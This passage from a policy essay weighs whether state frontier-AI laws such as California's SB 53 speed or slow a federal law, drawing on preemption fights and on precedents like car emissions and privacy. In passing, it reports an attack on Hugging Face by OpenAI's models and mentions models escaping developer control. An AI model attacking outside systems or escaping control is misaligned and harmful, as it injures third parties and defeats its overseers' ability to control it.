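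Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, made the argument about Congress in a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that state legislatures should sometimes "defer to the federal legislative efforts" and that SB 1047 was such a case. As evidence, they cited fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 and a 2020 law they had helped write, which led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. They added that only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries.

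Wiener (2024) had already answered Lofgren's first letter in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, telling her that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from banning TikTok. If lawmakers waited for completely clear standards, he wrote, they would never legislate. Wiener was asking for binding duties on developers. Hearings and research programs are real federal work on AI, but they do not impose such duties, and Lofgren and Eshoo's letter names no pending bill that would have done so.

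### A bad law can still lead to a federal one

Most of these objections, if correct, show that SB 1047 was a bad bill, but not that it would have made a federal law less likely. A badly drafted state law might even lead to a federal law sooner, because companies would press Congress to replace it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Duplication might waste money, but it would not stop those efforts. To show that a state law would crowd out a federal one, a critic has to explain what Congress would do differently because the state had acted.

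Newsom's veto in September 2024 left Congress free to act first, as the critics had wanted. Lofgren welcomed it, saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, then wrote to members who had urged the veto, asking them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, particularly its protection for whistleblowers (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). For the next year, neither Congress nor any state enacted a frontier AI law. By mid-2025, Congress was instead considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

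That year shows that the absence of state laws is not enough to produce a federal one. It is weaker evidence about what a different Congress would have done, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation from its first weeks. In the 2024 dispute, members of Congress clearly tried to use federal action to prevent state action, rather than the reverse, by citing unfinished federal work as a reason to stop a state law.

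### Less pressure on Congress

A state law could make Congress feel less need to act. Frontier models reach customers everywhere, so a developer that changes how it tests a model for California usually changes it for the whole country. California's vetoed SB 1047 would likely have become a de facto national standard, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*. People in Ohio would then have had much of the protection without a federal law, and their representatives would have had less reason to work on one.

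The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* argued the opposite in August 2024. It agreed that the federal government should ideally lead, but noted that House Republicans had ruled out supporting any new AI regulations. It said California could press Washington to set standards that would supersede the state's own by passing SB 1047, and that the law would serve as a backstop until then.

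By September 2026, three states had frontier AI laws and Congress was still under pressure to act. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (NPR, 2026) reported broader willingness among lawmakers to regulate AI development, though a law might not come quickly. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned AI's effect on electricity costs.

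The state laws had not satisfied everyone. But they are modest, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer had exposed a gap in California's law. A stronger state law might have dealt with the attack well enough that Congress felt less need to act. The public would then also lose less by not having a federal law, since it would already have much of the protection it wanted from one.

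### Officials who defend state law

Once a state has a law, some people have reasons to keep it. Its sponsors take credit for it, and officials gain powers and staff under it. Lofgren and Eshoo, for example, asked California to defer to Congress on AI, but said in the same letter that they had fought to protect the state's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from federal preemption.

California politicians quickly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress took up in 2025. In May, more than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders against it, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). In June, California House Democrats (2025) told Senate leaders that the moratorium would undo good work by the states, such as a California law on telling patients when a medical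 message comes from AI.

The House members complained repeatedly that the moratorium came with no federal alternative, so some of them might accept a national law that provided one. State privacy authorities objected more broadly. Their letter on the California Attorney General's website opposed any proposal that would "unduly constrain" state authority over AI, including a straightforward preemption of state law. The word "unduly" leaves some room for compromise, but officials with this view could well oppose a strong federal statute too.

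No state had enacted a frontier AI law when they wrote these letters. They were defending other AI laws and the power to pass more, and would have done so whether or not SB 53 later passed. California's politicians also don't always side with their state. Scott Peters, a San Diego Democrat who signed the August 2024 letter against SB 1047, helped release a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would replace the state frontier laws but let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, which may weaken one source of resistance.

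### A weak state law as the national limit

A federal copy of SB 53 would do more harm if Congress also barred states from improving on it with stricter laws. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but thought it far too weak to be the federal standard.

ARI objects that SB 53 provides no systematic check on companies' promises. It also objects that a company could declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law would not require a company to reduce a serious risk of catastrophe that it found in a model already in use, and it gives no agency emergency powers to step in.

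These gaps would matter more in a federal law because it would be harder to amend. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise SB 53 as the technology changes. Congress can take years to revise a law even when people generally agree that it should. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers and what those developers must report. The difficulty of amending federal law is a persuasive reason to judge SB 53 more harshly as a national standard than as a state law.

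Wiener thinks it would do well in either role. He said in early 2026 that it would make a "good national standard", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). He rejected the charge that companies assess themselves, arguing that experts and the public can read the frameworks and say which are poor. Public criticism can shame a company that publishes a weak framework, but it can't show whether a company follows a good one, so ARI's concern about verification remains.

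The Great American AI Act suggests that Congress would go further than SB 53 on audits. A large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check its compliance twice a year and assess whether its framework was adequate. No state requires that much. But the draft sets the same 15-day deadline as California for most incident reports, so New York and Illinois could end up with a weaker reporting rule than the one they chose.

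ARI had cited New York's original RAISE Act as a better example because it barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Hochul's amendments removed that ban. Congress still has plenty of state text to copy, but little of it now sets a required level of safety.

### A federal ban in response

A state law that companies find harsh or clumsy could provoke Congress into blocking state AI laws altogether. Ball and Rozenshtein's essay, which used SB 1047 as its main example of why Congress should preempt, was an early sign of this reaction. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium agreed that state action had provoked it. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues wrote in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* that big technology companies were trying to shut the states down because they had momentum.

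Passing only mild laws may not protect states from a federal ban, as the history of California's SB 53 suggests. In September 2025, the White House saw the bill as another reason to push for a federal block, according to an unnamed source cited by Albergotti (2025) in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. AI companies opposed the bill as a first step towards heavier regulation, he wrote, though Anthropic supported it. OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that opponents of building projects have used to delay them with lawsuits.

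The timing also suggests that frontier laws were not the main cause of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Congress was debating it in May 2025, before Wiener had rewritten SB 53 as a transparency bill for frontier developers. The moratorium would have covered many other state laws, including Colorado's on discrimination by AI systems, so a state that gave up its frontier bill would have removed only one of the reasons for the moratorium.

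In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Peter Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that Congress could safely wait to see whether state laws caused trouble. He pointed out that a single state law cannot create a patchwork, and that later states could easily copy the first. If badly written laws did multiply, he argued, Congress could preempt them then. The copying has since happened, with California's law as the model.

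Ball and Rozenshtein had rejected this approach a year earlier. They argued that AI companies make investment decisions years in advance, so a few years under a bad rule could do lasting damage to American competitiveness. This argument is stronger against SB 1047, which included shutdown and liability rules, than against a duty to publish a safety framework.

### Time and goodwill

Congress has limited time, and a dispute over preemption can use up the time and goodwill that a federal bill needs. The best evidence is the response to the Great American AI Act, a draft released on June 4, 2026, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Safety groups attacked the draft even though it contained much of what they had asked for.

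Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. Days before the draft's release, ARI began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did too little to justify preempting the states. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

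Existing state laws intensified the dispute. Trahan's office had to explain what would happen to the frontier AI rules in California, New York and Illinois, a question that would not have come up if there were no state laws to displace. The office said the bill would "federalize" those rules, but the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Much of the dispute would have happened without those laws, though. Carson objected that a ceiling would stop states from responding to new harms, and he could have said so even if no state had yet regulated frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz worries about 50 sets of rules, most of which don't exist yet. Leaving preemption out would have pleased the safety groups but probably lost support elsewhere. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally backed the effort despite disliking its "aggressive auditing regime",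 and it might not have accepted the audits in a bill that left every state law in place.

### A bird in the hand

Salib's main argument is that critics should reject a state law and wait for Congress only if they can describe a better law and have reason to expect it from Congress. He is skeptical of AI regulation in general but supports narrow laws against catastrophic risk. He made the argument in June 2025, when he defended the RAISE Act against Kevin Frazier. Frazier had criticized the act in the legal publication Lawfare for its vague terms, its badly sized penalties and the state's limited ability to enforce it. Salib replied that objections like these apply to almost any law.

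Salib thought the critics had done little to meet either condition. The Trump administration had rescinded Biden's order, and Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Salib noted that language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years, so the most dangerous systems might arrive before Congress acted.

His argument can hold despite some crowding out, as long as Congress was unlikely to act anyway. Suppose a federal law has a 4 percent chance of passing in the next few years, and passing a state law would halve that chance. The country would get the state law for certain, and the chance of a federal law would fall by 2 percentage points. If the chance were 60 percent, halving it would lower it by 30 points, and waiting could be the better choice if the federal law would be much stronger. These numbers are illustrative. The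 argument was strongest in 2025 because a federal safety law seemed very unlikely then.

Critics can now meet Salib's first condition more easily, because the draft Great American AI Act would require stricter audits than any state law and so is better in at least one important respect. The second condition is still hard to meet, because the sponsors have not formally introduced the draft and most of those who would otherwise support it dislike its preemption of state laws.

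The state laws have also turned out weaker than the bill Salib was defending, which required developers to take appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. States therefore gain less by acting before Congress than he expected, so even a small drop in the chance of a strong federal law matters more by comparison.

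## What happened with earlier technologies

Americans have argued about state and national rules before, over cars, food, electricity and personal data. In some cases, Congress passed a national law within a few years of the first state law. In others, Congress still has not passed one, even though dozens of states have passed their own.

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) try to explain the difference. They conclude that Congress acts most readily after state laws have begun to conflict and before they have become entrenched. At that stage companies fear the spread of state requirements more than any single federal rule, so they are willing to make a deal with people who want regulation. If this is right, state laws help bring about a national law at first and hold it back later.

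### Car emissions

California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of air pollution in Los Angeles, the political scientist David Vogel told Justin Fox (2018), in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment*. Carmakers opposed the limits and lost. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that they then argued that California's situation was unusual and gave Congress and other states no reason to act. A few years later, when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, carmakers asked for national standards.

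In 1965, Congress gave the executive branch the power to write car emissions standards. It did not override state rules until 1967, after a long fight over preemption, and it let only California apply for a waiver to keep setting its own. California's standards could be stricter than the federal ones but not weaker, and the other 49 states could not go beyond the federal standards. Carmakers had learned that they could accept two sets of standards, but not more.

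Vehicle emissions limits are the best example of state laws leading to a national one. Carmakers preferred to have no federal law while only California had limits, but they asked for one when they expected several different state laws. Developers of frontier AI models are not yet in that position, because the three states' laws are nearly identical.

California also kept its influence after Congress acted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver if the state's standards protect public health at least as well as the federal ones and the state needs them "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", according to Legal Planet's *Emmett Institute Publishes Issue Brief on California’s Clean Air Act* (2019). California has received more than 100 waivers since 1970. The EPA typically adopted the state's standards nationwide once California had shown that carmakers could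 meet them. New cars are now 99 percent cleaner than when regulation began.

Congress later let other states choose California's standards over the federal ones. By 2019 about a dozen had done so. Together with California, they accounted for about a third of U.S. car sales, enough to make California's rules a national standard in practice, according to & the West, a Stanford University publication.

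These waivers depend on continued support in Washington, though. Ann Carlson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, writes that Congress overturned three of them in 2025 at the urging of the Trump administration, which has also sued California over its requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. A state that accepts a special exception in a federal law can lose it decades later.

### Nutrition labels and genetically modified food

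Two disputes over food labels began similarly but ended very differently. In the late 1980s, many states were considering bills on nutrition labels. Food manufacturers sold nationally and feared having to meet different state requirements, so they lobbied Congress to preempt the states.

They did not get their way at once. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and enforcement distant. Members of Congress then wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change, which won the administration over. Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act in 1990. States could not exceed its standards, but the standards were high, and people who wanted better labels gained protection in every state.

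Supporters of labels on genetically modified food did much worse. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring these labels, and it took effect in July 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that barred states from requiring such labels and replaced Vermont's rule with a far weaker national one. Companies could, for example, print a code for shoppers to scan instead of stating on the package that the food was genetically modified. The Agriculture Department did not require companies to comply until 2022.

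Vermont was the only state with a labeling requirement in force, so companies did not yet face conflicting laws, but they could see more laws coming. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws in 2013 and 2014 that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, probably to avoid putting their own businesses at a disadvantage by acting alone. The food industry could see from these laws that one more victory for labeling might trigger several others. About half the states, including New York, had bills or ballot initiatives pending.

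Fu and Phillips-Robins think the content of Vermont's law also mattered. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Congress could therefore weaken the rule without appearing to endanger anyone. That would be harder with frontier AI, since many leading researchers think it could cause a catastrophe.

Vermont's law both helped and hindered. It led to a national law a little over two years after its passage, but the national law gave Vermonters less than they already had. A state legislature that hopes to force Congress to act has to consider what Congress is likely to pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that overriding a single state makes sense only if its rule is badly flawed and likely to become the national standard. SB 53 requires too little to provoke the reaction that Vermont's law did. A law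 that let California order a model shut down, as Newsom's November recommendations propose, would be more likely to provoke it.

### Consumer privacy

California passed the first broad state law on how businesses handle personal data in 2018. By the summer of 2022, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had followed. The total has since reached 23, including Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont in 2026, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies that wants a consistent national framework. Congress has not passed one.

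Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022. Senior Democrats and Republicans wrote the American Data Privacy and Protection Act together, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. The bill would have partly preempted state privacy laws. California's leaders objected, and Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker of the House, declined to bring the bill to a floor vote. Cameron Kerry recounts this history in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

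People who wanted strong privacy protection disagreed about whether a federal law was worth the loss of state laws. A coalition of 48 groups working on issues such as consumer protection, children and civil rights asked Pelosi to hold a vote. They would accept preemption in return for what the bill offered, above all its protection against discrimination in the use of personal data. Phil Weiser, the Colorado attorney general and the main force behind his state's law, would also support a preemptive federal law if it was at least as strong as Colorado's. Even California was divided, and Kerry spoke with influential representatives from the state who were ready to defy Pelosi if the bill reached the floor.

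Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an existing state law holding back a federal one. But even with Pelosi's support, the bill could easily have died in the Senate commerce committee, because the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, had not agreed to it.

Cantwell then wrote the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. McMorris Rodgers dropped its civil rights provision to satisfy some Republicans, and many of the groups that had supported the bill withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue companies. House Republican leaders made clear they would not take up the bill, and the full committee never voted on it.

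Preemption still contributed to the bill's failure. Kerry argues that a general privacy law has little chance unless states give up much of their authority and consumers get strong rights, including some right to redress. Changing either part of that bargain upsets supporters of the other. Some supporters of business also thought the bills left states too much authority. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) argues that the exceptions in the 2022 and 2024 bills undermined the purpose of preemption. In Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), privacy lawyer David Saunders says some past efforts failed for lack of support from lawmakers in California and other states who wanted to keep their own laws.

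House Republicans tried again in April 2026, this time without Democrats. Their SECURE Data Act would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would override all state laws related to its provisions. Kerry describes the draft as a composite of state laws and "maybe not the lowest common denominator but close to it". Unlike the earlier bills, it would not let individuals sue. It would let companies largely decide what data to collect, as long as they disclosed their purposes.

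ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal* (2026) defends this approach because states led by both parties have already adopted similar provisions. *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the bill falls short of even the weakest state laws. States have therefore given Congress a text to copy, as supporters of state legislation hoped, but the bill's sponsors have copied the more modest laws and would forbid the stronger ones. Critics of SB 53 fear the same outcome for AI.

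At a hearing in June, Republicans said that businesses needed one clear standard, while Democrats objected to weakening protection in the states with the strictest laws. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that Californians would lose the right to delete their data from every data broker in one step, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposed the bill, because a federal ceiling would limit what the state's legislature could do about new technologies. Hawaii has no general privacy law and was defending its power to pass one, so some of the resistance to preemption would exist even if fewer states had acted.

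The bill has not advanced since. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". The Democrats' victory in November makes this version even less likely to pass. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists privacy legislation among the new majority's possible priorities. But Democrats will still need Republican votes, as ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won’t Work* (2026) pointed out before the election.

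A narrower bill on children's online safety has done better. Leaders of both parties on the House committee agreed to a version that preempted fewer state laws, and it passed the House in June 2026. The Senate had not taken it up by September, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Lawmakers can evidently compromise on preemption when a bill is narrower in scope.

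None of this proves that the country would have a national privacy law if California had not passed its own in 2018. Congress had passed no general privacy law in the decades before then, and its most serious attempts came afterwards. California's law probably made a national one more likely because companies now had a reason to want it, but then made agreement harder because the state's politicians had a law to protect.

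### Data-breach notification

State laws on data breaches have spread even further. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. By 2018, every state had one. Business groups have long asked for a single national rule, and members of Congress have proposed many bills to create one, but federal requirements cover only particular kinds of data, such as health records.

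One explanation is that the state laws work well enough together. A company that loses data about customers in thirty states has to check thirty laws, which is expensive, but it can usually send notices that satisfy the strictest law. People in every state already have some protection, so few of them press Congress for more. This fits the argument that state laws reduce the pressure for a federal one.

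The state rules on reporting AI incidents also work well enough together, and developers could probably manage if twenty more states copied them. But a data breach notice directly helps the person whose data was stolen, whichever government requires it, while a report that a model has escaped its developer's control is most useful to an agency that can investigate and respond. A notice sent to an emergency office in Sacramento is much less useful if the federal government needs to act and does not receive it.

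Breach notification has also become part of the wider dispute over privacy. Pallone said at the June hearing that the SECURE Data Act would invalidate state breach laws along with many others. A separate national rule on breach notices might have been easier to pass.

### Electricity and airlines

Congress has often divided authority over a technology gradually, instead of choosing once between the states and the federal government. *AI Federalism* (Charlie Bullock, 2025) gives electricity and airlines as examples.

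Americans began using electricity at home in the 1880s, when power stations could be no more than a few miles from their customers. Cities did most of the regulating. As power began to travel further, states took over, starting in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, because the Constitution reserves interstate commerce to Congress. Nobody regulated those sales until Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935. The act gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states. The national law came about more because states had reached the limit of their constitutional power than because of the laws they had passed.

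With airlines, Congress began with safety, creating the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. In 1978 it reduced federal control over fares and routes and barred the states from regulating them. The states kept many other powers, such as zoning around airports and setting airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Both levels of government dealt with noise near airports, and Congress, agencies, local authorities and courts worked out the rules over decades.

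Bullock points out that nobody could have written a sensible rule on airport noise a few years after the first flight, because modern airports did not exist. This weakens the claim that an early state law fixes the final division of power. Congress can later take over part of the subject, as it did with electricity almost thirty years after states began to regulate it. But gradual adjustment offers limited reassurance to people who think frontier AI could cause a disaster within a few years.

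### Does the timing rule hold?

Fu and Phillips-Robins drew their rule from technologies on which Congress eventually acted. Consumer privacy is a fairer test of the rule because it is not one of their cases.

In the summer of 2022, the timing seemed right for a national privacy law. Five states had privacy laws, and California's differed in structure from the others. Technology companies wanted a single standard, and a congressional committee had almost unanimously approved a bipartisan deal. Congress still failed to act. The entrenchment of California's law does not seem to explain this, because the law was only four years old. California's emissions limits were at least that old in 1967, when Congress dealt with them by exempting the state. Congress could have tried the same with privacy, though companies would then have had to follow two sets of rules, and California's large market might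 have made its rules the national standard in practice.

Events since 2022 fit the rule better. Kerry expects the growing number of state laws to make a bargain harder, because more legislators and officials now have protections to defend. The most determined opposition came from one of the states with a law when there were only five, and now 23 states have a law that a federal ceiling could weaken.

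It is also unclear how much the state privacy laws conflict. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds that they have more in common than not. Nineteen of them share a template that began as a failed bill in Washington state. Companies can therefore reuse much of their compliance work across many states, so they may never have wanted a federal law badly enough to accept the strong protections that Democrats asked for in return.

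However, similar laws can diverge over time. Delaware has rewritten its privacy law, effective January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), the law will apply to companies that handle data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will require them to investigate the third parties that receive the data, which no other state requires. The frontier AI laws are about as similar today as state privacy laws were when states first copied the template. They could diverge in the same way, and by then their supporters may be less willing to give them up.

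When Congress did act, companies were responding mainly to state laws they expected. Carmakers turned to Congress when New York and Pennsylvania were only considering emissions limits. Food manufacturers did the same over state bills on nutrition labels, and Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law when no other state had one in force. This suggests that Congress could pass a federal AI law before state laws conflict. A credible prospect of much stricter or more varied state laws could be enough, and Newsom's recommendations may provide one.

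The idea of a favorable moment is older than the Carnegie study, and an earlier such moment passed without a federal law. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, used climate change to explain how state laws can lead both sides of a dispute to ask for federal rules at the same time. Companies want uniformity, while environmental groups and state governments want the whole country to share the cost and solve a problem that no state can solve alone. Conditions seemed promising because California had passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2006 and a group of northeastern states was setting up a market in emissions permits. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions nationally. The bill died in the Senate, and Congress has never passed a general cap on carbon dioxide.

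Jason Scott Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a different explanation, based on which states stood to gain. In Johnston's account, older industrial states already moving to control air pollution wanted national standards so that less developed states would have to bear similar costs. Most states did not want a climate law because they expected to lose from it, at least in the short and medium term. On this view, the number of state laws and how much they conflict matter less than how many members of Congress represent places that would benefit from a national law.

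Johnston's theory does not fit frontier AI well, because few states have a large developer and most would bear little of the cost of regulating one. That could make a national AI law easier to pass than a climate law. It also means that California has more to lose than other states from strict national rules, yet it has gone furthest in regulating its own AI industry.

### What a few cases can prove

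These cases show that state laws neither always prevent a national law nor always lead to one. Congress acted after the states did on car emissions and food labels, but it has not done so on data breaches, where all fifty states have passed laws. Anyone who says that a state AI law will help or hinder a national one therefore has to explain which case it resembles and why.

The cases also show that state laws can either help or hinder a federal law. Carmakers changed sides when they expected several state laws, and Pelosi blocked a federal bill to protect a state law. People can still dispute how often such things happen.

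These earlier cases cannot show how likely Congress is to act on AI. Writers on preemption tend to pick well-known cases, and a case usually becomes well known because Congress acted. Nobody has counted the subjects on which a few states passed laws and everyone else lost interest. Even a complete count would not show what Congress would have done if the states had not acted, which matters most. Carmakers might have faced federal emissions limits by 1970 anyway, given how much environmental legislation Congress passed in those years.

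Congress has also become more divided since it passed the laws on car emissions and nutrition labels with broad support from both parties. The privacy bills failed in a more divided Congress, and a national AI law would have to pass a similar one. So privacy is probably a better guide to the politics of AI than cars are, even though it is only one case. It is also the most discouraging case for people who expect state laws to lead to a strong national law.

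| Case | When states acted | How many states | Who or what pushed for a federal law | Federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California, early 1960s | One, with New York, Pennsylvania and others considering limits | Carmakers | Standards from 1965; a ceiling from 1967, with a waiver for California |
| Nutrition labels | Late 1980s | Many considering bills | Food manufacturers | A strict ceiling in 1990, which states can enforce |
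| Genetically modified food | 2013 to 2016 | One law in force, two conditional laws, and proposals in about half the states | Food industry | A weak ceiling in 2016 |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 5 by mid-2022; 23 by November 2026 | Technology companies and, in 2022, 48 advocacy groups | No general law; bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and a third has stalled |
| Data-breach notification | California, 2002 | All 50 by 2018 | Business groups | No general law; rules for some kinds of data |
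| Climate change | 2000s | California and a group of northeastern states | Environmental groups, state governments and some companies | No general cap on carbon dioxide; a bill failed after passing the House in 2009 |
| Electricity | From 1907 | Spread from state to state | Court rulings against state control of interstate sales | Divided authority from 1935, with retail sales left to the states |
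| Airlines | Over several decades | Many | Fatal collisions, then a wish for more competition | Federal safety rules from 1958; a ban on state control of fares and routes from 1978 |

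## Federal attempts to block state laws without replacing them

When Congress overrode state rules on car emissions and nutrition labels, it put national rules in their place. With AI, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried to block state laws first and leave national rules for later. They tried this through a budget bill in the spring of 2025, a defense bill that November and an executive order in December.

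### The 2025 moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws on May 13, 2025, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the full House passed it later that month. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Bullock). States could still have passed such laws (Senate Commerce Committee, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*), but they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. The Markup (2025) reported that the ban would have covered more than 20 laws signed in 2024 in California alone.

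The moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have used its ordinary fraud law against someone who ran a scam with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a law written specifically for AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the moratorium would block frontier-model laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill.

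Congress has overridden state law about as broadly before, but it put federal rules in place of the state ones. For example, states may not set requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones. Bullock notes that the federal government regulates those devices in great detail, whereas the moratorium came with no federal rules for AI companies.

A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd Rule bars such bills from including provisions that mainly concern policy rather than money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition on federal broadband grants and renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy.

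The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which has $42.5 billion to extend internet service, and the bill would have added $500 million. Cruz changed the wording again after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the new text probably still put all of the program's funding at risk. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws might have lost far more than its share of the $500 million.

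Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, Andrews reported for IAPP. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

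Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority. Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state laws within five months.

Still, some Republican senators opposed the ban because they thought their states had valuable AI laws and did not want to put broadband grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. Tennessee, for instance, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cochrane (2025), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that the ban would stop states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards".

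State laws helped to provoke the moratorium and then to defeat it. Politicians who defend their state's laws can obstruct a good national law, as California politicians did with a privacy bill in 2022. In 2025, such politicians helped to block the moratorium, which would have left the country with almost no rules written for AI.

### The defense bill

On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Because Congress passes the bill every year, members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept it for the sake of the rest. The sponsors had not published their text by November 24, when Bullock's essay first appeared. Bullock thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without the preemption provision.

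Scott Wiener compared the push for preemption to "Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A provision that nobody had debated in public was unlikely to win over senators who had just voted 99 to 1 against a similar one. The attempt gave President Trump no new powers.

### The December 2025 executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump signed on December 11, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws until that standard exists. The order objects that state laws differ from one another, that some push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. It names only one law, Colorado's, as an example.

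| Who must act | Task under the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026 and filed a statement in one against Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department | List onerous state laws by March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Commerce Department | Deny listed states the BEAD money left over for purposes other than building networks | No sign by mid-June that it had withheld any |
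| Other agencies | Consider giving grants only to states that do not pass such laws, or agree not to enforce them | No sign by mid-June that they had withheld any |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | Its deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list |
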